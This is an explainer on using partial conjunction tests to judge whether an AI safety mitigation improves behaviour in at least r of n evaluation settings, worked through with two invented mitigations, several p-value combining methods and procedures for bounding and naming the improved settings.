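# Partial conjunction tests for AI safety evaluations: does a mitigation work in at least r of n settings?

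## What an average over safety evaluations leaves out

A partial conjunction test is a statistical test of whether an effect is present in at least *r* of *n* studies, where the analyst chooses *r*. Setting *r* = 1 tests whether the effect is present in at least one study, setting *r* = *n* tests whether it is present in all of them, and values in between test claims such as "in at least four of six". The test comes from brain imaging. Researchers in genetics and medicine adopted it because they often have several studies of one question and want to know whether there is an effect in more than one of them.

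People who try to make AI models safer are in much the same position. They apply a *mitigation*, a change to a model or its deployment that should reduce some unwanted behaviour, such as extra training on refusing dangerous requests or a filter on the model's inputs. Then they compare the changed model with the unchanged one, the *baseline*, on several evaluations. Each evaluation has its own prompts, scoring rule and measured behaviour, and counts here as one *setting*.

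Safety evaluations often produce a separate score for each benchmark, and a common next step is to average the scores. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open language models from the Allen Institute for AI, gives an average over six safety evaluations. Several send the model harmful requests, some of which are wrapped in a jailbreak (a prompt written to get around the model's refusals). Another, XSTest, checks whether the model wrongly refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous. The report also gives the score for each benchmark, which matters because a reader who sees only the average can draw badly wrong conclusions.

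### Two mitigations with the same average

This example compares two invented mitigations, A and B, each tested in six settings. The figures are reductions in the rate of bad behaviour, in percentage points. If the baseline model misbehaves in 30 percent of its responses and the model with the mitigation in 22.6 percent, the improvement is 7.4 points.

| Setting | Improvement under A | Improvement under B |
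|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 23.7 |
| 2 | 5.3 | 0 |
| 3 | 4.1 | 0 |
| 4 | 3.1 | 0 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 0 |
| 6 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Average | 3.95 | 3.95 |

Each individual figure has a standard error of 2 points. An evaluation uses a limited number of prompts, and models answer with some randomness, so a rerun on fresh prompts would give a somewhat different number. The standard error is the typical distance between a measurement and the true value. About two-thirds of measurements fall within one standard error of the true value, and about 95% fall within two.

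Averaging six independent measurements cancels part of the noise. The standard error of the average is 2 divided by the square root of 6, or about 0.8 points, and it is the same for A and B. So both mitigations come out at 3.95 points, nearly five standard errors above zero, and somebody who sees only that line of the results cannot tell them apart. (Random-effects models, which also allow for how much the settings differ from one another, attach a far wider margin to B's average.)

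### Four claims

There are four different things the developer of a mitigation might want to say about it.

- It is better on average: the mean of the true improvements is above zero.
- It is better somewhere: at least one setting truly improved.
- It is better everywhere: all *n* settings truly improved.
- It is better in at least *r* of *n* settings.

Suppose the table shows the true values, without noise. All four claims hold for A, whatever *r* the developer picks. B is better on average and in at least one setting, but even "at least two of six" is false for it. A positive average guarantees that at least one setting improved, since six numbers that are all zero or below cannot have a positive mean, but it does not guarantee that a second one did.

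Conversely, a mitigation could improve five of six settings but do so much damage in the sixth that its average effect is negative. A count of improved settings also ignores the size of each improvement, so A's 1.0-point improvement in setting 6, if real, counts as much as its 7.4-point improvement in setting 1. Bogomolov and Heller (2022) acknowledge in their review of the field, *Replicability Across Multiple Studies*, that some statisticians find this unsatisfying. One remedy they mention is to count only effects above a minimum size that the analyst fixes beforehand.

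If real use consisted of the six settings in equal shares, and a bad response did equal harm in each, it wouldn't matter whether a developer shipped A or B, because both remove the same amount of bad behaviour. The average would then be the right number to look at. But developers rarely know what mix of situations a model will meet, and they usually run evaluations to learn about behaviour beyond the prompts in them. For that purpose, B's record is worrying because it shows no broader effect in the other five settings, and its one large success may come from some quirk of setting 1. Perhaps the training examples happened to resemble that evaluation's prompts, or the judge (the program or language model that scores each response as safe or unsafe) responds to a phrase that the model learned from the mitigation.

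An average may also combine outcomes that are too different for it to be informative. In *Meaningless Means*, the behavioural scientists Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2022) imagine a study of "the effect of walking", which brings people closer to the kitchen, burns calories and sometimes takes them off a cliff. Averaging these three outcomes on a common scale would teach us nothing. Simonsohn and colleagues accept averages over studies with identical manipulations and measures, but object to mixing unlike ones. A set of safety evaluations that covers jailbreaks, flattery and wrongful refusals is closer to the unlike kind, even when every score is a percentage.

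### Lopsided averages in practice

B is an extreme case, but milder versions are common on AI leaderboards. In *Position*, Oh (2026) compared the top models on each of ten public leaderboards in pairs and applied three checks to whichever model had the better mean. The model had to win on more than 60 percent of the tasks, lead by more than a fifth of the task-to-task variation (the standard deviation of the differences), and keep its lead when up to a fifth of the datasets were removed. Depending on the leaderboard, between 39 and 75 percent of the winners failed at least one check. Having more tasks did not help much. On a 57-subject knowledge test, the failure rates stayed about the same when Oh used only seven of the subjects.

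A passes all three of the same checks. B has a large enough lead, but it wins in only one of six settings and loses its lead when that setting is removed. The arithmetic from Oh's leaderboards carries over to safety mitigations, but the percentages do not, because the leaderboards mostly measure capability rather than safety and compare rival models rather than a mitigation with its baseline. *The Flaw of Averages* (2025) reports a related pattern within 19 language-model benchmarks, where the total score was more likely to overstate a model's broad competence when its performance was uneven across subject areas.

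The clearest example in safety testing concerns a different kind of change, the addition of a scaffold, which is software that manages a model's work on a task. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) ran six models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and inside scaffolds. One scaffold, map-reduce, splits a prompt into pieces, has the model work on them separately and merges the answers. It lowered measured safety by 7.3 points, pooled over all models and benchmarks. On the sycophancy benchmark, which tests whether a model tells users what they want to hear, it lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8 points on the same questions. The mean of those two changes is a gain of one point, which describes neither model. Gringras also estimated the reliability of a single composite safety score, on a scale from 0 to 1, at 0.25, with a 95 percent interval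 from 0 to 0.88. That interval is too wide to show that composite scores are useless, but also too wide to justify basing a decision about releasing a model on one.

Some researchers already use a different kind of average. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents search for training methods that reduce failures such as deception, and scored each method on three to five safety benchmarks. For each benchmark, they computed how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method had closed, as a share of that gap. They then took the geometric mean of the shares, which is the *k*-th root of the product of all *k* shares. A method therefore scores zero overall if its result on even one benchmark is at or below the untrained model's.

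This separates A from B. If the baseline misbehaved 30 percent of the time in every setting, each mitigation would close 13 percent of the gap by the ordinary mean, while by the geometric mean A would close 11 percent and B zero. The geometric mean seems a good target for optimisation, but it has a weakness as a way of deciding what is true, because it makes no allowance for measurement error. If A's true improvements were exactly those in the table, and each was measured with a standard error of 2 points, a rerun would show no improvement over the baseline in at least one setting, usually setting 6, about 42 percent of the time. A's score would then drop to zero by chance.

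### Telling improvement from noise

A *null hypothesis* is the possibility that the data must make implausible before we can accept the claim of interest. For a single setting, the *component null hypothesis* is that the mitigation does not improve behaviour there. The *global null hypothesis* is that it improves behaviour in none of the *n* settings. The *partial conjunction null hypothesis* is that it improves behaviour in fewer than *r* of them. Rejecting this last hypothesis supports the claim that the mitigation improves behaviour in at least *r* of the *n* settings.

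The *one-sided p-value* is the probability of a result at least as favourable to the mitigation as the one observed, if the null hypothesis of no improvement were true. It is one-sided because only results in the favourable direction count. In setting 3, A improved behaviour by 4.1 points, about two standard errors. If A did nothing there, noise alone would produce a figure at least that high about 2 percent of the time, so the p-value is 0.02. Across the six settings, A's p-values are 0.0001, 0.004, 0.02, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.31. B's is around 10⁻³² in setting 1 and 0.5 in each of the others, since a useless mitigation has an even chance of scoring above or below zero. A p-value is not the probability that the mitigation is useless, although people often read it that way.

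*Alpha* is the probability of a false claim that the analyst is willing to accept, conventionally 0.05. The analyst rejects a null hypothesis when its p-value is at or below alpha. By that rule, A shows an improvement in three of the six settings (1, 2 and 3), but each test could be a false alarm. *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing* (Dror, Baumer and colleagues, 2017) considers 100 independent tests where no effect exists. On average five will look significant, and the chance of at least one false alarm is 99.4 percent. With six such tests of a useless mitigation, that chance is still about 26 percent, so a count of improved settings needs its own error guarantee.

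It would be just as wrong to conclude that A did nothing in settings 4, 5 and 6. *Power* is the probability that a test detects a real improvement, and here it is modest. With a standard error of 2 points, a single setting passes at alpha 0.05 only if the measured improvement is at least 3.3 points. A true improvement of 5 points would pass about 80 percent of the time, and a true improvement of 3 points only about 44 percent. Requiring every setting to pass lowers power much further. If A truly improved all six settings by 3.95 points each, all six would pass in only about 6 percent of attempts. This is the main argument for claiming an improvement in at least *r* settings rather than in all of them. As Bogomolov and Heller point out, a larger *r* makes the claim stronger but reduces the power to establish it.

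*Meta-analysis* is the standard remedy for low power. It combines the results of several studies, by averaging their effects or merging their p-values, and can find an effect that no single study was large enough to show. For both A and B, a test on the average gives a p-value of about 7 in 10 million, which rejects the hypothesis that the mitigation brings no improvement in any setting. That rejection is correct for both mitigations, but for B it is correct only because of setting 1.

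Bogomolov and Heller illustrate the gap with a hypothetical case from Uri Simonsohn's *Small telescopes* (2015). One experiment finds that people levitate 9 inches off the ground on average, and another finds 0 inches. The mean is 4.5 inches, a height neither experiment observed, and the second experiment did not replicate the levitation. Replication would require both experiments to find that people levitate, though not necessarily to the same height.

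A meta-analysis can even rank lopsided evidence above consistent evidence. *Admissibility in partial conjunction testing* (Wang and Owen, 2016) compares two hypothetical sets of five p-values. In the first set, one p-value is 10⁻²⁰⁰ and the other four are between 0.4 and 0.7. In the second, all five are between 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻⁶. Fisher's and Stouffer's methods, two of the most widely used for merging p-values, both rank the first set as stronger evidence, although a technical fault in one study could have produced its extreme value.

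An effect confined to one study is not necessarily a fault. Bogomolov and Heller describe how researchers linked more than 70 regions of the genome to Crohn's disease in people of European ancestry but could confirm only a few of them in East Asian populations. One proposed explanation for an unconfirmed region is that natural selection made its link to the disease specific to Europeans. Likewise, B may really have fixed the behaviour in setting 1, but it would be a mistake to advertise that as a general improvement.

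### Where the test comes from

Brain-imaging researchers faced the problem when they wanted to show that several tasks all activate the same region, which they call a conjunction. The usual analysis tested the null hypothesis that no task had an effect, so rejecting it supported only the conclusion that at least one task did. A valid test for an effect in every task existed, but Friston, Penny and Glaser (2005), in *Conjunction revisited*, considered it very conservative and mostly unnecessary. They proposed testing for more than *u* effects out of *n*, with *u* depending on the design of the experiment. The developers of SPM, a software package for analysing brain scans, added this option.

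Yoav Benjamini and Ruth Heller developed the general theory in 2008, using a test that sets aside the most favourable results and checks whether the rest still show an effect. Benjamini, Heller and Yekutieli (2009), in *Selective inference in complex research*, examined a study that tried to replicate genetic risk factors for type 2 diabetes. Medical statisticians then applied the method to systematic reviews of health care, and Wang and Owen used it to test whether newer anticoagulants prevent strokes across different subgroups of patients.

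Dror and colleagues brought partial conjunction tests to language processing in 2017. Researchers there had long compared algorithms on many datasets and counted the wins informally. Dror and colleagues replaced this with a count whose chance of being too high stays below alpha, and tried it on four tasks, including parsing sentences from different domains and classifying the sentiment of reviews. They asked whether one algorithm beats another on at least *u* of *N* datasets. The question about A and B is the same, with a mitigation and its baseline in place of the two algorithms, but nobody appears to have published such an analysis of a safety mitigation.

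## How the test is computed

Let *k* be the number of settings, out of *n*, in which the mitigation truly improves behaviour. Nobody observes *k* directly. For a chosen *r*, the partial conjunction null hypothesis is

$$H_0^{r/n}:\; k<r$$

When *r* = 1, this is the global null hypothesis that no setting improved (*k* = 0). When *r* = *n*, it is the hypothesis that at least one setting did not improve.

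When r is between 1 and n, the null hypothesis covers several situations. "At least two of six" is false if no setting improved or if exactly one did, whichever one it was and however large the improvement. A valid test has to keep the probability of a false claim at or below alpha in all of these situations. The difficult case is a single very large improvement, because it produces a tiny p-value that carries no information about the other five settings.

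### Sort, discard, combine

Benjamini and Heller's test has three steps:

1. Sort the *n* p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Discard the *r* − 1 smallest.
3. Combine the remaining *n* − *r* + 1 with any standard method for testing a global null hypothesis.

The combined figure is the p-value for the partial conjunction null. Tran (2026), in *Uniformly Improved Adaptive Filtering Procedures for Replicability Testing with FWER Control*, explains the intuition behind the second step. Even when this null is true, up to *r* − 1 settings may have real effects, and their p-values can be arbitrarily small. If the remaining results still show an improvement after the test sets aside the *r* − 1 most favourable, then at least *r* settings must have improved.

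The same p-value can also be computed by testing groups of settings. If at least two of three settings improved, then every pair contains at least one that improved. So one can test each pair for at least one improvement and take the largest of the three p-values, which is how *Interpolation and coherence in multiple testing* (2026) writes the two-of-three test. For general *n* and *r*, each group has *n* − *r* + 1 settings. Bogomolov (2021), in *Testing partial conjunction hypotheses under dependency, with applications to meta-analysis*, explains that the two procedures agree if a larger p-value in one setting can never make the combined p-value smaller, because the group with the largest individual p-values then has the largest combined p-value.

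### Why the result is valid

If the null hypothesis is true, *k* is at most *r* − 1, so at least *n* − *r* + 1 settings did not improve. Nobody knows which settings these are, but an analyst who did could combine the p-values from exactly *n* − *r* + 1 of them. This would be an ordinary test of a true global null hypothesis, with a false-alarm probability of at most alpha.

The real test uses the *n* − *r* + 1 largest p-values from the whole list. When both groups are sorted, each of these is at least as large as the p-value in the same position in the hidden group, so the combined p-value is at least as large too. The real test therefore rejects only if the hypothetical test would also reject, which happens with probability at most alpha.

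The real test's false positive rate equals alpha only when *r* − 1 settings have enormous effects and the rest have none. The p-values from those *r* − 1 settings are then practically zero, and the test discards them. The remaining p-values come from settings with no effect, so each is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and a well-calibrated combining method rejects on them with probability alpha. Liang, Zhang and Janson (2024) call this the least favourable null case in *Powerful Partial Conjunction Hypothesis Testing via Conditioning*. They consider it generally unrealistic because it strictly requires infinitely strong effects, but mitigation B, with its single huge improvement, comes very close.

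### Four combining functions

A combining function turns several p-values into one. The remaining *m* = *n* − *r* + 1 p-values, in increasing order, are *q*₁ ≤ … ≤ *q*ₘ.

**Fisher's** method works with the product of the p-values:

$$P=\Pr\!\left(\chi^2_{2m}\ \ge\ -2\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ln q_i\right)$$

The product can't serve as a p-value by itself, because it is small even when nothing has happened. Three unremarkable p-values of 0.5 multiply to 0.125. If no setting improved and the settings are independent, minus twice the sum of the logarithms follows a known distribution (chi-squared with 2*m* degrees of freedom), and the formula looks up how unusual the observed value is. A version that needs only a pocket calculator, with *w* for the product, is

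$$P=w\sum_{j=0}^{m-1}\frac{(-\ln w)^j}{j!}$$

**Stouffer's** method turns each p-value into a z-score, the number of standard errors by which the result lies above zero. It adds the z-scores and divides by the square root of *m*:

$$P=1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Phi^{-1}(1-q_i)\right)$$

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

**Simes'** method multiplies the smallest remaining p-value by *m*, the next by *m*/2, the next by *m*/3 and so on, and takes the smallest of these products:

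$$P=\min_{i}\ \frac{m\,q_i}{i}$$

**Bonferroni's** method uses only the first of those products:

$$P=\min(1,\ m\,q_1)$$

Since *q*₁ is the *r*-th smallest p-value in the original list, the Bonferroni version of the test multiplies that p-value by *n* − *r* + 1. The result is never smaller than the Simes p-value, but it stays valid however the settings depend on one another, which matters when evaluations share data or a judge. If the settings are independent, an analyst can instead use the Šidák formula, 1 − (1 − *q*₁)ᵐ, which Tran proves is valid and never gives a larger p-value than Bonferroni, though the difference is usually small.

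### Mitigations A and B again

A's p-values, to one more decimal place than before, are 0.0001, 0.004, 0.020, 0.061, 0.081 and 0.31. To test "at least four of six", we discard the three smallest. The product of the other three is 0.00153, and its negative natural logarithm is 6.48. Fisher's formula gives 0.00153 × (1 + 6.48 + 6.48²/2) = 0.044. The table shows the same calculation for every *r* and all four combining functions.

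| Claim about A | p-values combined | Fisher | Stouffer | Simes | Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 6 | 6 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 0.0006 | 0.0006 |
| At least 2 of 6 | 5 | 0.0004 | 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| At least 3 of 6 | 4 | 0.008 | 0.003 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| At least 4 of 6 | 3 | 0.044 | 0.023 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| At least 5 of 6 | 2 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| All 6 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

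With Fisher's function, the data support an improvement in at least four of the six settings, although only three settings have p-values below 0.05. The evidence for a fourth improvement comes from settings 4, 5 and 6 combined. None of them is convincing alone, but if only three settings had improved, the other three would rarely do this well together by chance. The test does not identify which settings improved.

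The Simes and Bonferroni functions support only "at least two of six" on the same data. An analyst has to choose the combining function before seeing the results, because computing all four and reporting the most favorable result would push the rate of false claims above alpha.

In the Bonferroni column, the p-value for "at least five" is lower than the p-value for "at least four", although five is the stronger claim. The multiplier drops from 3 to 2, while the p-value it multiplies barely rises. Wang and Owen report a similar pair in their analysis of anticoagulants, 0.235 for 16 of 18 patient subgroups and 0.211 for 17 of 18. Such reversals are one reason why a lower bound of *r* on the count requires rejecting all the nulls for 1, 2, …, *r*.

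For B, the test at *r* = 1 gives a p-value of about 10⁻²⁶ with Fisher's function, so B almost certainly improved at least one setting. Stouffer's function at *r* = 1 gives B the same p-value as A, because with equal standard errors it tests the average, which is the same for both. At *r* = 2 the test discards setting 1, leaving five p-values of 0.5. Fisher's function combines these into 0.73, Stouffer's and Simes' into 0.5, and Bonferroni's into 1, so none of the four supports an improvement in a second setting.

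Bogomolov and Heller show the same contrast with two examples of three studies each. In the first, every study has a p-value of 0.09. No single study is significant, but Fisher's version gives a p-value of 0.047 for an effect in at least two of the three. In the second, the p-values are 0.00001, 0.2 and 0.4. The p-value for the global null is 0.00009, but the p-value for an effect in at least two of the three is 0.28.

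### Why counting significant results fails

Calling an effect replicated once two studies have p-values of 0.05 or less is valid only when there are exactly two studies, because then every study must pass. Bogomolov and Heller consider ten studies, one of which has an effect so strong that it always passes. If the other nine have no effect, the chance that at least one of them passes anyway, and the effect is wrongly called replicated, is 1 − 0.95⁹, or 37 percent. Even if none of the ten studies has an effect, two or more will pass by luck about 9 percent of the time.

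For a mitigation like B, using the shortcut would lead to a claim of replicated improvement in 23 percent of attempts. The same problem affects higher counts. A has three p-values below 0.05, but if only two of its settings had truly improved, and both were certain to pass, there would still be a 19 percent chance that at least one of the other four would also pass.

A stricter fixed threshold still fails when there are many studies. With one strong effect, a threshold of 0.005 gives an acceptable false-claim rate of 4.4 percent for ten studies, but 39 percent for a hundred. The threshold therefore has to depend on the number of studies. The Bonferroni version of the partial conjunction test is the simplest way to do this. To claim an effect in at least two of ten studies, it requires the second-smallest p-value to be at most 0.05/9, or about 0.0056.

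The shortcut can also miss evidence of an effect. It finds nothing in the three studies with p-values of 0.09, because it uses only whether each study passed.

### Choosing a combining function

All four functions control false claims when the settings are independent, so the choice between them depends on power. Simes' and Bonferroni's functions do best when a few of the remaining settings have very strong evidence. Fisher's and Stouffer's add up moderate evidence from many settings, so they do better on A.

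Wang and Owen compared three of these functions in a simulation with eight studies of unequal size, testing for an effect in at least two. When exactly two studies had effects, Simes' function was the most powerful over a large range of conditions, because the test sets aside one of the two real effects, leaving one among seven studies, and Simes' function is good at finding a single extreme value. When four or six studies had effects, a weighted form of Stouffer's function could have more power than Fisher's, as long as the effects did not vary too much in size. The differences were noticeable mainly where power was between 0.4 and 0.6. *Partial Conjunction Analysis in Neuroimaging* (2025) describes Fisher's function as having excellent power for a wide range of signals, so it is a reasonable default when the number of settings with effects is hard to predict. Stouffer's function is more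 sensitive to a setting where the mitigation seems to have done harm, because a strongly negative z-score cancels positive ones, whereas a p-value near 1 adds almost nothing to Fisher's sum.

The weighted Stouffer function suits safety evaluations because they differ so much in size. It gives each z-score a weight proportional to the square root of the sample size (when the measurements are equally noisy), so an evaluation with nine times as many prompts gets three times the weight. With unequal weights, the *n* − *r* + 1 settings with the largest individual p-values do not always give the largest combined p-value, so the analyst has to compute the combined p-value for every group of *n* − *r* + 1 settings and take the largest.

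Suppose three settings have z-scores of 2.5, 2.3 and 0, and the second has three times the weight of the others. Discarding the first setting, which has the smallest p-value, and combining the other two gives a p-value of 0.015 for "at least two of three". Discarding the second setting instead gives 0.039, which is the valid answer. With six settings there are never more than 20 groups to check, so the extra computation is trivial. Wang and Owen warn that it becomes substantial when both *n* and *r* are large.

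### Can any test do better?

Wang and Owen asked whether the recipe gives an *admissible* test, meaning that no other valid test is at least as powerful in every situation and more powerful in some. They compared it only with *monotone* tests, in which stronger evidence in one setting can never turn a rejection into a non-rejection.

The main theorem applies when the p-values are independent or positively dependent. It also requires the mild condition that an effect in any setting could in principle be large enough to be detected almost with certainty. For every valid monotone test, there is then a test of the "largest p-value over all groups" form that is at least as powerful whatever the true effects are, so there is no need to consider monotone tests of any other form. If the test must also treat all settings alike, this form reduces to the original procedure of sorting the p-values, discarding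 the smallest ones and combining the rest.

By a second theorem, a test of this form cannot be improved if the combining function used within each group is admissible for that group's global null hypothesis, the final p-value goes to zero whenever the p-values of any *r* settings do, and a further technical condition holds. Bonferroni's function fails the first condition when settings are independent, because the Šidák formula improves on it.

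An admissible test can still produce puzzling results. Wang and Owen describe two sets of five p-values, both tested for at least four real effects. In the first set, three p-values are 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and the others are 0.049 and 0.8. In the second, the four smallest are all 0.048 and the fifth is 0.8. Most people would probably find the first set more impressive, but Fisher's version gives them almost the same p-value, 0.166 for the first and 0.164 for the second.

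The test discards the three smallest p-values in each set, and the two that remain are nearly the same in both. In the first set, three effects are beyond doubt, but the claim of a fourth depends on the better of two weak results. Wang and Owen explain that the p-value measures evidence about how many effects there are, and three overwhelming results provide little evidence about whether there is a fourth. For a mitigation, this means a very strong result on one benchmark can't make up for weak results on the others.

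Without the restriction to monotone tests, every test of this kind has a more powerful valid alternative, but not one that a scientist would want to use. For example, suppose we test two settings for a change in either direction and want to show that both changed. The standard test rejects when both p-values are at most 0.05. We could also reject when both are at least 0.95. If one of the settings truly did not change, its p-value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so the chance of rejection is at most 5 percent whatever the other p-value is. The enlarged test is therefore valid, and it is strictly more powerful. But a p-value of 0.95 or more means that the measured change was almost exactly zero, so under the added rule we would conclude that both settings changed when we had measured almost no change in either.

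A test can go further and reject whenever both p-values fall in the same one of twenty equal intervals between 0 and 1. Its false-claim rate is exactly 5 percent in every null situation. Wang and Owen found that it gains power only where power is near or below alpha, and they took the example as a reason to abandon the unrestricted criterion rather than the recipe.

### The cost of guarding against the worst case

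The standard test reaches its full alpha only in the least favourable case under the null hypothesis. In all other null cases it makes false claims less often than alpha allows, so statisticians call it conservative. The extreme case is *r* = *n* = 2 with no effect in either setting. Both p-values must then fall below alpha by luck, so the false-claim rate is alpha squared, or 0.0025 instead of 0.05, as *Two-stage Adaptive Testing of Large-scale Mediation Hypotheses* (2026) notes. With six settings, *r* = 2 and Bonferroni's function, the false-claim rate is about 0.15 percent if the mitigation has no effect in any setting, and 4.9 percent if it has an enormous effect in exactly one.

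A low rate of false claims comes with low power to detect weak effects. If a mitigation truly improves two settings by 3 points each, and each setting passes its test 44 percent of the time, as before, both pass only about 20 percent of the time. *A covariate-adaptive test for replicability across multiple studies* (2025) reports that power is lowest when *r* = *n*, because the null hypothesis covers more situations as *r* grows.

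Much of the recent research on this problem comes from genomics, where researchers test thousands of genes at once. AdaFilter, the procedure that Tran improves, first drops genes that look unlikely to have effects in even *r* − 1 studies, which leaves fewer tests to correct for. Because such methods need many hypotheses, they could help a laboratory that screens hundreds of candidate mitigations on the same evaluations, but not a developer with a single mitigation.

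Liang and colleagues developed a test for the single case. When two-sided tests are used to check whether both of two settings changed, the standard test requires the weaker result to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. That threshold is correct if the stronger effect is infinitely large, since the weaker result then always comes from the setting without an effect. If the stronger effect is modest, chance will often make its result the weaker one. The weaker result then tends to be closer to zero, so a lower threshold would be enough.

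Liang and colleagues show that estimating the stronger effect from its own result and setting the threshold to match still leaves the test highly conservative when both effects are close to zero. They therefore also condition on the stronger result, calculating how large the weaker result would typically be in only those repetitions of the experiment where the stronger result came out exactly as observed. This brings the false-claim rate close to alpha in every null situation, and slightly above it in some. They correct for the excess by running the test at a stricter level, for example 0.0425 instead of 0.05.

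The conditional test was tried on four independent datasets about Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease, with 1,871 genes in common. At alpha 0.05 and with Fisher's function, it declared an effect in at least two of the four datasets for 27.0 percent of the genes, 15 percent more than the standard test did. The gain was 34 percent for at least three datasets and 84 percent for all four. The true answer for each gene is unknown, so these gains measure only how many more claims the test makes. The evidence that the claims are trustworthy comes from the simulations. The 84 percent figure also needs some caution. When *r* = *n* only one p-value remains, so the Fisher and Simes versions are the same test and should show the same gain, but the published table gives 66 percent for Simes.

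The method assumes that results are independent and errors are roughly normal, although it also worked in simulations with moderate departures from normality. Liang and colleagues list the corrected levels for up to five settings and provide code to compute them for more. Their tests are two-sided, but they mention that the method can be adapted to the one-sided tests needed to claim an improvement.

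The conditional test can also stop rejecting when the evidence in one setting gets stronger, a problem similar to that of the strange tests that Wang and Owen ruled out. Suppose two results are 0.50 and 0.49 standard errors from zero. Each has a two-sided p-value of about 0.62, so neither shows any sign of an effect. Applying the definition of the conditional test gives a combined p-value of about 0.02, so the test rejects. This happens because the weaker result is about as large as it could be, given the stronger one. If the stronger result is 3 standard errors from zero instead, the combined p-value rises to about 0.6 and the test no longer rejects.

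The test is still valid, since its rate of false claims stays at alpha. But a claim that a mitigation works in both of two settings would not be convincing if neither result were distinguishable from zero. Anyone who uses the conditional test for a safety claim should also report the standard p-value, and should be suspicious when only the conditional p-value is small.

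## Counting and naming the settings that improved

So far the analyst has fixed *r* in advance, but a developer rarely has a reason to ask about four settings rather than three, and would usually prefer to know how many settings improved. The partial conjunction test can provide a lower bound on that number. The analyst tests *r* = 1, then *r* = 2, and so on, and stops at the first null hypothesis that the test does not reject. The bound is the largest *r* for which the test rejected the null hypothesis.

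For mitigation A, the p-values from Fisher's function stay below 0.05 up to *r* = 4, so the bound is four of the six settings. Those from Bonferroni's function stay below 0.05 only up to *r* = 2, so the bound is two. Three settings have individual p-values below 0.05, but this count has no error guarantee. For mitigation B, all four combining functions give a bound of one.

### Why scanning r needs no correction

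This procedure runs several tests without needing a stricter threshold, although multiple testing normally requires one. Heller (2011) gives a short proof in *Discussion of "Multiple Testing for Exploratory Research"*.

Let *k* be the true number of improved settings. The null hypotheses for *r* = 1, …, *k* are all false, so it is never a mistake to reject them. The bound is too high only if the analyst goes on to reject the null hypothesis for *r* = *k* + 1, which is true. A valid test does that with probability at most alpha. The null hypotheses for still larger *r* are true as well, but the analyst reaches them only after making that first mistake, so they add no further risk. With *L* for the bound and *p*₍*k*+1₎ for the p-value of the claim "at least *k* + 1",

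$$\Pr(L>k)\;\le\;\Pr\left(p_{(k+1)}\le\alpha\right)\;\le\;\alpha$$

If all *n* settings improved, the bound cannot be too high at all.

With Bonferroni's function, testing in order can prevent an analyst from making a claim that would have passed if tested alone. Suppose three settings each have a p-value of 0.03. The Bonferroni p-values are 0.09 for "at least one", 0.06 for "at least two" and 0.03 for "all three". An analyst who committed beforehand to the claim "all three" could make it, but one who tests upwards from *r* = 1 has to stop at the first test, with a bound of zero. Fisher's function gives 0.002, 0.007 and 0.03 on the same data, so the bound is three.

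With 95 percent confidence, the true number of improved settings lies between the bound and *n*, so A's Bonferroni bound of two is not evidence that the other four settings failed to improve. To argue that an effect is confined to a few settings, one needs an upper bound, and Bogomolov and Heller cite a 2023 paper by Heller and Aldo Solari with methods for computing one.

The analyst also has to choose the settings before seeing the results. Heller warns that the bound may be too high if the analyst picks a promising subset afterwards and computes the bound on that subset alone. Heller suggests that researchers who need to explore first use part of the data, say 100 of 500 subjects, to choose the hypotheses and the combining function, then run the test on the rest. An evaluator could do the same with a fifth of the prompts in each evaluation, though the test would lose some power.

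### Naming the settings

Somebody who hears that A improved at least four of six settings will ask which four. Dror and colleagues point out that, with Fisher's function, naming the four with the smallest p-values has no error guarantee. For example, the Fisher bound is two for the three studies with p-values of 0.09 each, but the three results are identical, so there is no basis for choosing two of them.

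Shenhav, Heller and Benjamini (2015), in *Quantifying replicability in systematic reviews*, explain that the bound can exceed the number of individually significant results because it pools evidence. Several results in the same direction can raise it together, even if none is significant alone. One of their examples is a review of 11 trials of taxanes, a class of chemotherapy drugs, in early breast cancer. Only three trials were significant by themselves. The p-value was 0.028 for an effect in at least six trials and 0.063 for at least seven, so the bound at the 0.05 level was six. If at least six trials had an effect, at least three of them must be among the eight that were inconclusive.

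Dror and colleagues recommend Holm's 1979 procedure for naming the settings that improved. It compares the smallest p-value with alpha/*n*, the next with alpha/(*n* − 1), the next with alpha/(*n* − 2) and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. The settings with p-values before that one count as improved. The probability of wrongly naming one or more settings is at most alpha, regardless of how the settings depend on one another.

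For A, the smallest p-value is 0.0001, which is below its threshold of 0.05/6, or 0.0083, so setting 1 passes. Setting 2 also passes, because its p-value of 0.004 is below 0.01. Setting 3 has a p-value of 0.020, which is above its threshold of 0.0125, so the procedure stops. Holm's procedure therefore names settings 1 and 2.

The Bonferroni bound for A is also two because Holm's procedure and the Bonferroni version of the partial conjunction test set the same condition on the *r*-th smallest p-value. Holm's procedure requires it to be at most alpha/(*n* − *r* + 1), and the Bonferroni test requires it, multiplied by *n* − *r* + 1, to be at most alpha. An analyst who uses the Bonferroni bound can therefore always name the settings it counts. The Fisher bound is often higher but doesn't identify the settings. Dror and colleagues suggest reporting both the count and Holm's list, with Fisher's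 function for the count if the datasets are independent and Bonferroni's if they may not be.

Hochberg's procedure, which Dror and colleagues mention, is a more powerful alternative to Holm's, but it requires independence or certain kinds of positive dependence. It uses the same thresholds but starts from the largest p-value and works down. It would therefore identify all three settings with p-values of 0.03, but it still identifies only two settings for A.

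With more work, the analyst can also use Fisher's function to name individual settings that improved. Heller discusses a method by Jelle Goeman and Solari that gives the same bound as the partial conjunction test for the full set of settings, and also names individual settings when possible. To name a setting, the analyst has to reject the global null hypothesis for every group of settings that includes it. With six settings, each belongs to 32 such groups.

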